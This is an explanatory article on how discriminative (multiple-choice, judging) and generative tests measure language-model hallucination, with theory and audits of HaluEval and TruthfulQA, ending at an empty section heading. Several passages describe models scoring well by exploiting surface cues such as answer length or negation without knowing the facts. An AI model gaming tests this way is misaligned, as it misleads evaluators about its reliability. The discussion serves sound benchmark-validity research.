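# Can multiple-choice tests measure the hallucinations a language model writes on its own?

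## The two kinds of hallucination test

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likely ones. This process doesn't check the text against a record of facts, so the model can write a fluent, confident sentence that is false, which researchers call a hallucination.

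Years of work have reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), tested a dozen models with questions about small simulated worlds such as a game of chess. The best models made almost no errors when reporting what was directly in front of them, but they still made mistakes about what they had seen earlier and what would happen next.

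Tests of how much a model hallucinates can be generative or discriminative. In a generative test, the model writes its own answer and somebody checks it. In a discriminative test, the model judges finished text or chooses among several texts. Many published hallucination scores come from discriminative tests, although most users want to know how much a model hallucinates in its own writing.

### What counts as a hallucination

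A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Researchers dispute both parts of this definition.

The words "presents as fact" exclude abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, and hedged guesses such as "I am not sure, but maybe". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this restriction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five large conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

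Researchers also disagree about which reference a statement must contradict to count as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general knowledge would call it correct. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, name the two standards source faithfulness and world factuality. A statement can meet either standard and fail the other. For example, a summary that repeats a wrong date from its source is faithful but false. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports a hallucination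 rate should first state the reference that settles what is true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

Researchers classify unsupported statements differently. Those who study summarisation have long counted any detail missing from the source document as a hallucination, even if it is true, whereas Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that nobody can check as unknown. The difference matters less for multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, which mostly supply no source and test for factual errors.

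### One fact in four formats

Suppose the fictional Tarn Skerry lighthouse was first lit in 1871. A researcher can turn this fact into a test item in four ways.

| Format | What the model receives | What the model does | What the researcher counts | A guesser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | "When did keepers first light Tarn Skerry? Answer: in 1874. Does the answer contain a hallucination?" | Replies yes or no | Right verdicts | 50%, if half the answers shown are false |
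| Choosing | "When did keepers first light Tarn Skerry? (A) 1868 (B) 1871 (C) 1874 (D) 1887" | Names one option | Items on which it names the true option | 25% with four options |
| Choosing, with likelihood scoring | "Tarn Skerry guards the northern channel." Then, one at a time: "Keepers first lit it in 1868", and the same sentence with 1871, 1874 and 1887 | Assigns each sentence a probability | Items on which the true sentence scores highest | 25% with four sentences |
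| Open question | "When did keepers first light Tarn Skerry?" | Writes an answer | Correct answers, hallucinations, abstentions | About 1% correct for a random year from the right century |

The first three rows are discriminative tests and the last is a generative one. Terms vary between papers. *UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on Chinese news, uses "discriminative" only for judging and calls choosing "selective". Some benchmarks come in more than one format. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2022, has a version with written answers as well as multiple-choice versions.

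The false options in the choosing items (1868, 1874, 1887) are distractors. In most hallucination benchmarks, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a language model writes them. That model is the drafting model. The tested model is the one whose hallucinations the researcher wants to measure, and a false statement that it produced itself is its own error. The drafting model and the tested model are usually different systems, and this difference causes most of the problems with these tests.

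In the judging format, a model that replies "yes" to everything also scores 50%. To catch this, some researchers pair each item with its opposite and give credit only when the model gets both right, which lowers the score to 25% for guessing and to zero for always replying "yes". Some models score far below 50%. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 6.68% on question answering for Alpaca, a small open model of that year. That score is too low to result from guessing, but it could probably result from replies that the scoring program was unable to use.

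Sometimes a detector scores how suspect each text looks instead of answering yes or no, as a judging item requires. Researchers then report the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated text above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 gives the hallucinated text the higher score in about four out of five such pairs.

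Likelihood scoring needs more explanation, since nobody puts a question to the model at all. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, take a passage *t* from a corpus, keep its real next sentence as the true completion, and have a drafting model write three false variants. For each completion *c* they compute

log p(*c* | *t*) / |*c*|

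that is, the logarithm of the probability that the tested model assigns to *c* after *t*, divided by the number of tokens in *c*. The completion with the highest value counts as the model's choice. The division is there because every extra token lowers the probability of a sentence. A completion of 8 tokens with a log probability of −16 scores −2.0, and one of 12 tokens with −21 scores −1.75, so the longer one wins although it is less probable as a whole. The comparison covers those four sentences only. What the model would have written if left alone, which may be none of them, does not enter.

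Answers to an open question can't be graded by matching letters to a key, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether each answer contains a hallucination. This is easy when the answer is just "1871". But a model may well reply that keepers first lit the lamp in 1871, that an engineer called Pell designed the tower and that it stands 34 metres tall, which gives the judge three statements to check. The result then depends very much on whether the test counts answers or statements. If ten answers contain five statements each, and one statement in every answer is false, then all of the answers contain a hallucination, but 20% of the statements are hallucinations.

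An open question also lets the model abstain. Kim and colleagues sort each reply as correct, an expression of uncertainty or a committed error, and only a committed error can be a hallucination. A model that always answers "I don't know" therefore gets nothing right but never hallucinates. A multiple-choice question normally doesn't offer that option, so a model that would have abstained on the Tarn Skerry question must pick a year.

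### Why researchers took to supplied text

Discriminative tests take little work to build. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called CIEM, built by having a language model turn the existing labels of 4,929 photographs into nearly 73,000 yes-or-no questions. People who checked the questions found errors in about 5%. Scoring takes almost no work, because a program compares each reply with the answer key.

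Checking free text costs more than scoring a multiple-choice test. To label 5,000 replies that ChatGPT had written to ordinary requests, Li and colleagues recruited thirty people and had three of them read each reply. Researchers must also pay for new checks with every new model, because each model writes different sentences, whereas they can reuse the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Using a language model as the checker saves money, but that model hallucinates too, and Qi and colleagues warn that it may verify one falsehood with another.

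Muhlgay and colleagues give a better reason than cost for testing a model on supplied text. If a researcher lets the model write and then checks the result, the model's output in effect determines which facts are tested. A model tends to mention common facts, so rare ones, on which it may be weakest, hardly count. For example, a model writing freely about lighthouses will mention Alexandria but may never mention Tarn Skerry. Supplied text fixes the same list of facts in advance for every model. An open question about a named fact also does this, but only for short answers, because in a long biography or report the model again selects what to mention.

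Generative tests nevertheless remained in use. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which covers models that take images as well as text, found more emphasis on generative benchmarks than on discriminative ones, although each generative benchmark needs its own metric and discriminative ones can use plain accuracy. In the later overview by Chen and colleagues, 12 of the 27 benchmarks for models that describe images are discriminative, nine are generative and six combine the two.

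### The assumption behind the score

A discriminative test is scored by the percentage of verdicts or choices the model gets right. Treating that percentage as a measure of hallucination assumes that a model that can tell false text from true will write less false text. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues describe this as the view that a model's ability to write reliably is "contingent upon" its ability to tell the two apart. They add that neither judging nor choosing examines what the model itself writes.

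The assumption sounds reasonable, and for people it often holds, more or less. It bundles together three claims, though, and each of them could fail while the others stand:

1. The distractors resemble the tested model's own errors.
2. The tested model picks the true text because of what it knows, and not because of surface cues.
3. What the model recognises as true governs what it writes.

The distractors in a multiple-choice test may not resemble the errors a model makes on its own. Suppose that the tested model, when it writes freely, dates Tarn Skerry to 1859. The item above offers 1868, 1874 and 1887 as wrong answers. The model may reject all three, pick the correct date, 1871, and still write 1859 whenever a user asks. To check for a resemblance, researchers can collect the model's free answers to the same questions and count how often the distractors appear among them. In 2023, Liang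 and colleagues doubted that distractors would match a model's own errors, at least when researchers specify the kind of error in advance. The instructions for HaluEval do this by telling ChatGPT, for instance, to misunderstand the question. Liang and colleagues did not test their argument and left a comparison of the two sets of errors to future work.

A surface cue is any feature of the wording that lets a model tell true options from false ones without knowing the fact. It can be length, vagueness, or a difference in style between options drafted by a model and options taken from an encyclopaedia. Muhlgay and colleagues try to keep such cues out by requiring each false completion to be grammatical and to differ from the true one by only a small edit. A simple way to check for cues is to show the model the options without the question. If the options are 1868, 1871, 1874 and 1887, the model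 can't know which is right without the question, so if it still beats 25% over many such items, it has found a cue. The check is less conclusive when the options are whole sentences, because a model may recognise a true sentence without needing the question.

The claim that recognition governs writing is the hardest to settle. Liu and colleagues point out that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still make overconfident statements when it sees only part of the evidence, while a model with a poor picture could avoid hallucination by abstaining. Kim and colleagues give a more concrete reason for doubt. They ask a model the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings, and sort its confident errors into two kinds. They call an error a confabulation if no version brings out the right answer, in which case the model probably lacks the fact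 or cannot retrieve it. They call it a semantic illusion if some version does, since the model could retrieve the fact but wrote something false anyway. A multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, so the model may well choose correctly on the same questions that produce semantic illusions when it writes. This is an inference from their definitions, as they did not test multiple-choice versions of the questions.

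Researchers can test the link directly by giving one model the same facts in both formats and checking whether it writes correctly about the facts it recognises. They can also rank many models on a discriminative test and a generative test, then compare the rankings with a rank correlation. The usual measure, Spearman's coefficient, runs from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (identical rankings). With five models, two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbours give 0.9. Similar rankings are weaker evidence than a result on a single model, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better on most tests, so two tests can rank models alike even if recognition has little influence on writing.

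## What theory says about choosing correctly and writing correctly

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model must write many falsehoods if its probabilities separate true text from false text badly. But a model whose probabilities separate them well may still write many falsehoods, so a good multiple-choice score doesn't establish that a model rarely hallucinates. Theorists working on a more abstract model of learning have found settings in which a program can learn to write only true statements, although no program could learn to tell whether a writer is reliable.

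### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech start from a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible replies to a prompt into valid ones and errors, and count "I don't know" as valid. Half of the test items come from the model's training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors drawn at random, each equally likely. For the Tarn Skerry lighthouse, half of the items would give the true year, 1871, and half a wrong year.

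The language model can itself be used as the classifier for this task, because it already assigns a probability to every reply. If a prompt has *K* possible errors, the classifier accepts each reply whose probability is above 1/*K* and rejects the rest. With 200 plausible wrong years, the threshold is 0.005, the probability each would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over them.

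Let *g* be the share of errors among the replies that the model writes, and *m* the share of Is-It-Valid items that the threshold classifier gets wrong. The theorem is

*g* ≥ 2*m* − *k*/*K* − *δ*

Here *k* is the largest number of valid replies to any prompt, and *K* is the smallest number of errors. The fraction *k*/*K* is small whenever a question has many wrong answers. A question about a birthday has two valid replies (the date and "I don't know") and 364 errors, so the correction is about half a percentage point. The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to replies above the threshold and the share of the training data above it. When both corrections are small, the generative error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate.

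Suppose a model knows the birthdays of half the people in some group. For the others, it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, and neither the model nor its training data ever abstains. The classifier accepts the dates the model knows and rejects every date for the other people, since 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364. It classifies all the false items correctly but gets half of the true items wrong, so *m* is 25%. The gap *δ* is zero, so by the theorem the generative error rate must be at least 49.5%. The actual rate is 49.9%.

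The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

- **Accepted errors.** Any particular error makes up at most 1/(2*K*) of the test items for its prompt, because the errors share half of the test between them. The model gives that error a probability above 1/*K*, or it would not have passed the threshold. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to *g* as to *m*.
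- **Rejected truths.** Suppose a share *r* of the training data lies below the threshold. The classifier rejects all of it, which adds *r*/2 to *m*. The model must itself put a total probability of about *r* below the threshold, give or take *δ*. Valid replies can take up no more than *k*/*K* of that, since there are at most *k* of them and each has at most 1/*K*. The remainder falls on errors.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

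The theorem has force only while *δ* is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it normally is after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If a model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's own plots for GPT-4, which the paper reprints, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. A chat model can therefore escape the bound. One that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and if its training data rarely abstain, its *δ* is close to 1 and the right-hand side drops below zero. (Kalai and colleagues blame the hallucinations that survive later training largely on tests that reward guessing.)

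The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. No classifier can beat chance on a birthday that never appeared in the training data. The paper concludes that, on such facts, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also constructs a learning procedure that comes close to this minimum, so the bound could not be much lower. For obscure facts, then, poor recognition and frequent hallucination go together because both come from missing data, at least in a base model that answers even when it doesn't know.

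### Why a good score sets no ceiling

The inequality gives a lower bound on the generative error rate. If the classifier makes no mistakes, *m* is zero and the bound is zero or negative, so the theorem allows any error rate.

A small invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a model answers the open question about Tarn Skerry with these probabilities:

| Year | Probability | Item with the original distractors | Item with 1859 added |
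|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 (true) | 0.30 | Option, highest score | Option |
| 1859 (the model's favourite false answer) | 0.50 | Absent | Option, highest score |
| 1868 | 0.02 | Option | Absent |
| 1874 | 0.02 | Option | Option |
| 1887 | 0.02 | Option | Option |
| All other years together | 0.14 | Absent | Absent |

Under likelihood scoring, the model chooses 1871 on the original item every time, because it gives 1871 a probability of 0.30 and 1868 only 0.02. Yet a user who asks the open question gets a false year 70% of the time when the software samples an answer. If the software always takes the most probable answer instead, the user gets 1859 every time. Replacing 1868 with 1859 in the test item makes the same model fail it every time.

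A well-calibrated model will regularly give the true answer a probability of 0.30 and a false answer 0.50, because calibration means that answers given a probability of 0.30 are true three times in ten.

The threshold classifier does no better at exposing the problem. If there are again 200 plausible wrong years, and the model spreads the remaining 0.14 of probability evenly over the 196 that have no row of their own, the classifier correctly accepts 1871 but wrongly accepts 1859 and the three distractors. Those are four of the 200 wrong years, so it misjudges 2% of the false items and 1% of all items. The model therefore gets 99% of Is-It-Valid items right, even though 70% of the answers it writes are wrong.

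This result doesn't depend on poor calibration, although *δ* is 0.14 here. If the model instead gives 1859 all of the remaining 0.70, *δ* is zero and the classifier is wrong on only 0.25% of the items, but the model still writes a falsehood 70% of the time.

The one exception is when the classifier makes no mistakes and *δ* is zero. The model then can't hallucinate, because all the training data lie above the threshold, so all of the model's probability must too, and no errors lie there. But this guarantee requires checking the classifier against every plausible error. In the last example, accepting just one error out of 200 was enough to invalidate it. A benchmark with three distractors per question falls far short of such a check.

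### How real benchmarks differ from the theorem

The errors in the Is-It-Valid problem are random, whereas those in a benchmark have usually been drafted to mislead. Drafted errors could make a test more informative if they match the errors the tested model tends to make, and less informative if they don't. They also undermine the one inference the theorem supports, from a bad judging score to frequent hallucination. Suppose a model gives 1871, the correct year, a probability of 0.99 and 1874 a probability of 0.01, and every false item in a judging test says 1874. Both years pass the threshold of 0.005, so the classifier accepts both and is wrong on half of the items. Putting *m* = 50% into the inequality would imply that nearly everything the model writes is false, when the true figure is 1%. The proof avoids this problem by spreading the false items evenly over all the possible errors,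 which benchmarks don't do. A model can therefore hallucinate rarely despite a bad score on drafted distractors, or often despite a good one.

The theorem's classifier also applies a threshold to the model's probabilities, whereas a judging item uses the model's reply as the verdict. The proof doesn't connect that reply to the probability that the model would write the text being judged as its own answer. A model that replies "yes" to every judging item gets half of them wrong even if its probabilities separate true and false text perfectly. Conversely, developers could train a model to give better verdicts without changing its answers to open questions. Likelihood scoring is closer to the theorem because it uses the model's probabilities, but it compares a few options with each other, not with a fixed threshold.

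Kalai and colleagues do prove a separate result for multiple choice. If each prompt has exactly one valid reply among *C* options and abstention is impossible, then for some threshold

*g* ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · *m*

The factor is 1.5 with four options and 1 with two. The calibration term disappears, so the result is simpler than the general theorem. The proof uses a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, so that the chance of accepting a reply equals its probability, and then averages the classifier's mistakes.

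The "generative" error rate here is the rate at which the model picks a wrong option when it samples from the *C* options, so this result doesn't connect choosing to free writing. In the toy case, the model would pick 1871 in 83% of such draws from the original options (0.30 out of 0.36), and 1859 could never come up because it isn't one of them.

The general theorem makes other simplifications that affect how it applies to ordinary use. An answer counts as one error however many false statements it contains, although Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. Whether a reply is an error depends on the prompt alone, so the theorem doesn't cover a user who asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The theorem also assumes that the training data are free of errors. Real data contain mistakes that a model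 can copy, so the theorem's lower bound on errors is probably too low.

### Writing correctly without knowing which language is true

Kalai and colleagues say that generating valid text is in a sense harder than classifying it, because a writer must implicitly judge each candidate reply. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare writing with a different kind of recognition in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) and find writing far easier.

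The theory concerns a game between an adversary and a learner. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and shows the learner its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. The learner responds after each string and gets no feedback on whether it was right. In the identification version, it must name the secret language. In the generation version, it must produce a string from that language that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds "in the limit" if it makes no more mistakes after some finite number of steps.

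Suppose the strings are integers, and the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for every integer *a*, "all integers from *a* upwards". The learner can always generate a correct new number by adding one to the largest shown so far, whichever language the adversary picked. But no learner can reliably identify the language. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do in case that is the answer. The adversary then shows −1 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and repeats this for ever. Every integer is eventually shown, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a slightly richer version of this argument, using arithmetic progressions.

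Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which few collections of languages allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why a learner can fail if it writes from the first language on the list that contains every string shown so far. If an earlier language contains the secret one plus other strings, no true example ever rules it out, and the learner keeps writing from it, including false strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm that works. At step *n*, the algorithm considers the first *n* languages on the list, arranges languages that fit the examples in a chain, each inside the one before, and writes from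 the last one. After enough examples, the secret language is in the chain. Every language after it lies inside it, so whatever the learner writes is correct, although it never finds out which language the adversary picked.

The learner gives up breadth to achieve this. The languages further down the chain can cover less and less of the secret one, and in the integer game the learner never produces a negative number that the adversary has skipped. Kleinberg and Mullainathan liken the early phase, when the learner writes too broadly, to hallucination. They compare the later narrowing to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a small part of what they should, as a chatbot would if it kept to a few safe subjects.

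This also explains why the result doesn't contradict the Is-It-Valid theorem, which concerns models that fit the full distribution of their training text, including obscure facts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version with prompts, in which the adversary supplies the start of a string and the learner must complete it. Any valid completion counts in that version, whereas a user who asks when keepers first lit Tarn Skerry wants a specific fact, the year.

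The game also sets no limit on how late the learner's last mistake can come, and until then the learner may be wrong at every step. A hallucination benchmark tests a model at one moment, and the theorem is compatible with any error rate at that moment.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) brings the game somewhat closer to real models by letting the learner make mistakes forever, provided that the long-run share of steps with a mistake does not exceed some number *β*. This changes nothing for countable collections, since a learner can already generate from those with finitely many mistakes. But a learner can generate from some larger collections only if it may make infinitely many mistakes, even if their long-run rate is zero. For every rate *β* above zero, there is a collection that a learner can handle at that rate and at no lower one. There is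 also a collection on which an adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a correct string.

Panigrahi and colleagues observe that a learner can keep its share of mistaken steps low by repeating true strings. The same applies to any measured error rate. If a model writes 1,000 sentences, of which 990 repeat the same ten truths and ten are different falsehoods, only 1% of its sentences are false, but half of its distinct claims are. To measure the share of distinct claims that are false, they study a version of the game in which the learner may not repeat itself, and find the same kind of hierarchy.

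### Detecting whether a writer is reliable

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learner with a detector. The paper treats each language as the set of all statements true in some possible world, and a language model as the set of statements the model can output. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would output any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all of the model's outputs are true.

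Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those countable collections that allow identification. If the true world can be identified, a detector can go through all possible statements in order, looking for one that the model outputs and that is false in that world. Conversely, any working detector can be used to build an identifier. The identifier first discards every candidate world that lacks one of the true statements seen so far. This leaves some worlds that contain all the true statements plus some false ones, which true examples can never rule out. The identifier therefore runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a language model, and the detector eventually flags the worlds with false statements as hallucinating. Eventually, the first world on the list that passes both tests is the true one.

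The integer game shows how detecting hallucinations differs from writing correctly. Suppose a model can output every integer. If the truth is "from 0 upwards", the model hallucinates, and the detector must report this after enough examples. The adversary then shows −1, waits for the detector to report a hallucination again, shows −2, and so on. Over the infinite game, the adversary shows every integer, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong infinitely often. A learner that adds one to the largest number shown so far makes no mistakes in the same game.

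So recognising can be harder than generating, but the comparison favours the generator, which picks its own statements and may keep to safe ones. The detector must judge any model the adversary chooses, including everything that model could ever output. A judging item requires a verdict on only one text. In this framework, a trivial rule gets any single text right in the limit by calling it false until it appears among the true examples. The rule would be useless in practice because it rejects every true text it hasn't yet seen. The impossibility result is therefore no evidence that models must do badly on judging items.

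Karbasi and colleagues also leave out prompts, limits on computing power, errors in the training data and statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. They argue that these omissions strengthen their negative result, because real detection should be even harder. The same reasoning weakens their positive result, that detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. The detector checks whether the model would output any of these statements and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds one.

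This works because the labelled list eventually covers every possible statement, including every falsehood the tested model would write. If the list held only falsehoods written by another model, the detector could check the whole list without finding one that the tested model would output, and so pass a model that gives every user the wrong answer 1859.

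## Audits of the answer options: surface cues and whose errors they contain

HaluEval (Li et al., 2023) contains 30,000 false texts that ChatGPT wrote on instruction. For the question-answering part, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a question, the correct answer and a background passage, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". They also prescribed the type of error, such as contradicting the passage or answering too vaguely. For a question about a Conservative politician's party, ChatGPT wrote "Labour Party". It wrote two versions of each false answer and picked the more plausible one, because Li and colleagues wanted hard items.

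A model that hallucinates unprompted works under different conditions. It usually has no correct answer in front of it, and it writes what it finds probable, not something it has orders to get wrong. Li and colleagues also collected errors of this kind. Among 5,000 replies that ChatGPT wrote to ordinary requests, their labellers found hallucinations in 977, or 19.5%. In one, a user asks for the oldest photo of a cat, and ChatGPT describes a daguerreotype of 1840 called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which the labellers marked as a hallucination. (The 19.5% probably overstates how often ChatGPT hallucinated at the time, because Li and colleagues kept only the requests on which three of its replies differed most.)

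### Answer length and other surface cues

In HaluEval's question-answering part, the true answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and its instructions partly explain the gap because they allowed a false answer to have "about 5 more words" than the true one. But the false answers were about 9 words longer on average.

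To test how well such cues reveal which answers are false, Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording: its length, the average length of its tokens, the variety of its words, how much it hedges, how many negations it contains and whether it opens with one. The classifier had no access to the question and no way to represent facts, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs real research conclusions with false answers written by a model. Length alone gave 0.710 on MedHallu, so other cues must have contributed.

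In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, advises against using HaluEval at all. Marking every answer longer than 27 characters as false gets 93.3% of the question-answering items right. ChatGPT evidently made little use of length, since it got only 62.59% right when Li and colleagues tested it in 2023.

The leak therefore doesn't explain the 2023 scores, but it makes a high score hard to interpret. A newer model that gets 93% may know the facts, but it may also have learned, perhaps from HaluEval items in its training data, that long answers tend to be false.

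Freely written errors also tend to be longer than correct answers, but length is a weaker clue to them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on open questions and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. Length alone distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other. Refusals may explain some of this difference in length, because the grading counted them as hallucinations and a refusal can be longer than a short answer.

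Some features of the wording give the answer away more than others. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. False answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0, but the two kinds were almost equally likely to contain a number (71.1% and 66.9%). A benchmark designer can remove the length cue by matching the lengths of true and false answers. This also removes a real but weak sign of hallucination, which is acceptable in a test of knowledge.

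### Tests that hide the question

A more general check is to train a model to guess the right option from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one part of each benchmark and testing it on another. Apart from TruthfulQA, the benchmarks in this table test general or expert knowledge and don't specifically target hallucination.

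| Benchmark | Who wrote the false options | Guessing | Trained model that sees only the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | People | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | Mostly people, for examinations | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | As MMLU, with more options from GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | People with help from a language model | 10% | 34% |

Options written by a model seem to reveal more about which answer is correct. The margin over guessing is 14 percentage points on MMLU and 31 on MMLU-Pro, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. The trained model scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

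These scores show how much information the options contain, but a tested model may use little of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B picked the right option on MMLU-Pro only 23% of the time when it saw the options without the question. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that sees both does not necessarily answer from the options alone.

Some of the 83% on TruthfulQA may come from knowledge rather than style, since a model can recognise a sentence such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine" as true without seeing the question. The six-feature classifier, which has no such knowledge, gets 68.9% on the same version.

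Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In their method, answer matching, the tested model answers the open question, and a second model judges whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This comparison is easier than deciding whether an answer is true.

They tested the method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose written answers a program can check exactly. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The tested model was Qwen2.5-7B.

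| How the answer was graded | Agreement with the exact check (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, matching against the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3, matching against the reference answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice verdict was wrong, the model chose the correct option but got the problem wrong in writing. These were mathematics problems, where a model can test each option or work backwards from it. Options may help less with a fact such as the year keepers first lit Tarn Skerry.

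Answer matching works only if the question's wording is enough to determine a specific answer. "Which of these lighthouses is the oldest?" can't be answered without the options. Grading responses only as match or no match also puts "I don't know" in the same category as a confident wrong answer, so a test of hallucination would need a third category for abstention.

### TruthfulQA and its two-option version

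The false options in TruthfulQA come from people. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who created the benchmark, wrote questions about popular misconceptions because they expected models to learn these from human text. They also wrote many paraphrases of each answer to help grade open answers, and used these paraphrases as options when they turned the questions into multiple-choice items.

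This made some items easy to solve without any knowledge. One asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of the four options mention drugs in slightly different words, and the fourth mentions the loss of innocence. Since only one option can be right, the odd one out is the best guess.

TurnTrout combined this rule with another, which discards any option that, if true, would make another option true as well. On 256 questions, the two rules could in theory get 79.6% right, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Turner later said that a labelling mistake had probably made the 79.6% estimate slightly too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules without seeing the questions, it got about two-thirds right.

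The TruthfulQA team replied with a version that has one true and one false option per question. They chose each false option by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to resemble the true option in format and length. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlated very highly, and the team concluded that models had probably not exploited the old shortcuts much. They added that a model that uses extra options as clues should do better when it has more of them, yet nearly all models did better with two options.

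That last argument is weak, because a guesser scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five. The correlation is better evidence, but it could also arise if models that know more are better at spotting shortcuts.

The original scoring method is a separate reason to trust some of the old results. Lin, Hilton and Evans used likelihood scoring, which shows the model one option at a time, so the model can't compare the options and pick the odd one out. That shortcut became available when other researchers started showing all the options together.

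The six-feature classifier's 68.9% shows that some cues remain in the new version. Most of the classifier's success comes from negation. A web page by the same team, *judging by the cover*, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The cue is partly legitimate, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But a model that has only learned to contradict the questioner will look truthful on this benchmark.

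Namjoo and colleagues tested this on two new sets of 131 questions. In one, a language model wrote the answers naturally. In the other, it reversed the usual cues, so that the false answer was longer, hedged more and opened with a negation. They trained classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of nine models. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 63.4% of the natural pairs right but only 26.7% of the reversed ones, far below the 50% that guessing would give. It had learned the style of true answers in TruthfulQA, so it usually picked the false answer when that answer was written in the same style.

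The team then removed the 314 pairs that contributed most to the leak and retrained the classifiers on the remaining 476. The Llama classifier improved to 45.0% on the reversed pairs and stayed about the same on the natural ones, at 61.1%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs.

Removing the pairs had less effect on the ranking of models. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between scores on the full and the cleaned benchmark was 0.915, while random cuts of the same size gave 0.961 on average. So the cues don't seem to determine which of these models score higher. But the largest of the 14 has only 14 billion parameters and several date from before 2023, so the results could differ for newer models.

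### What PARALLAX shows about supplied and freely written answers

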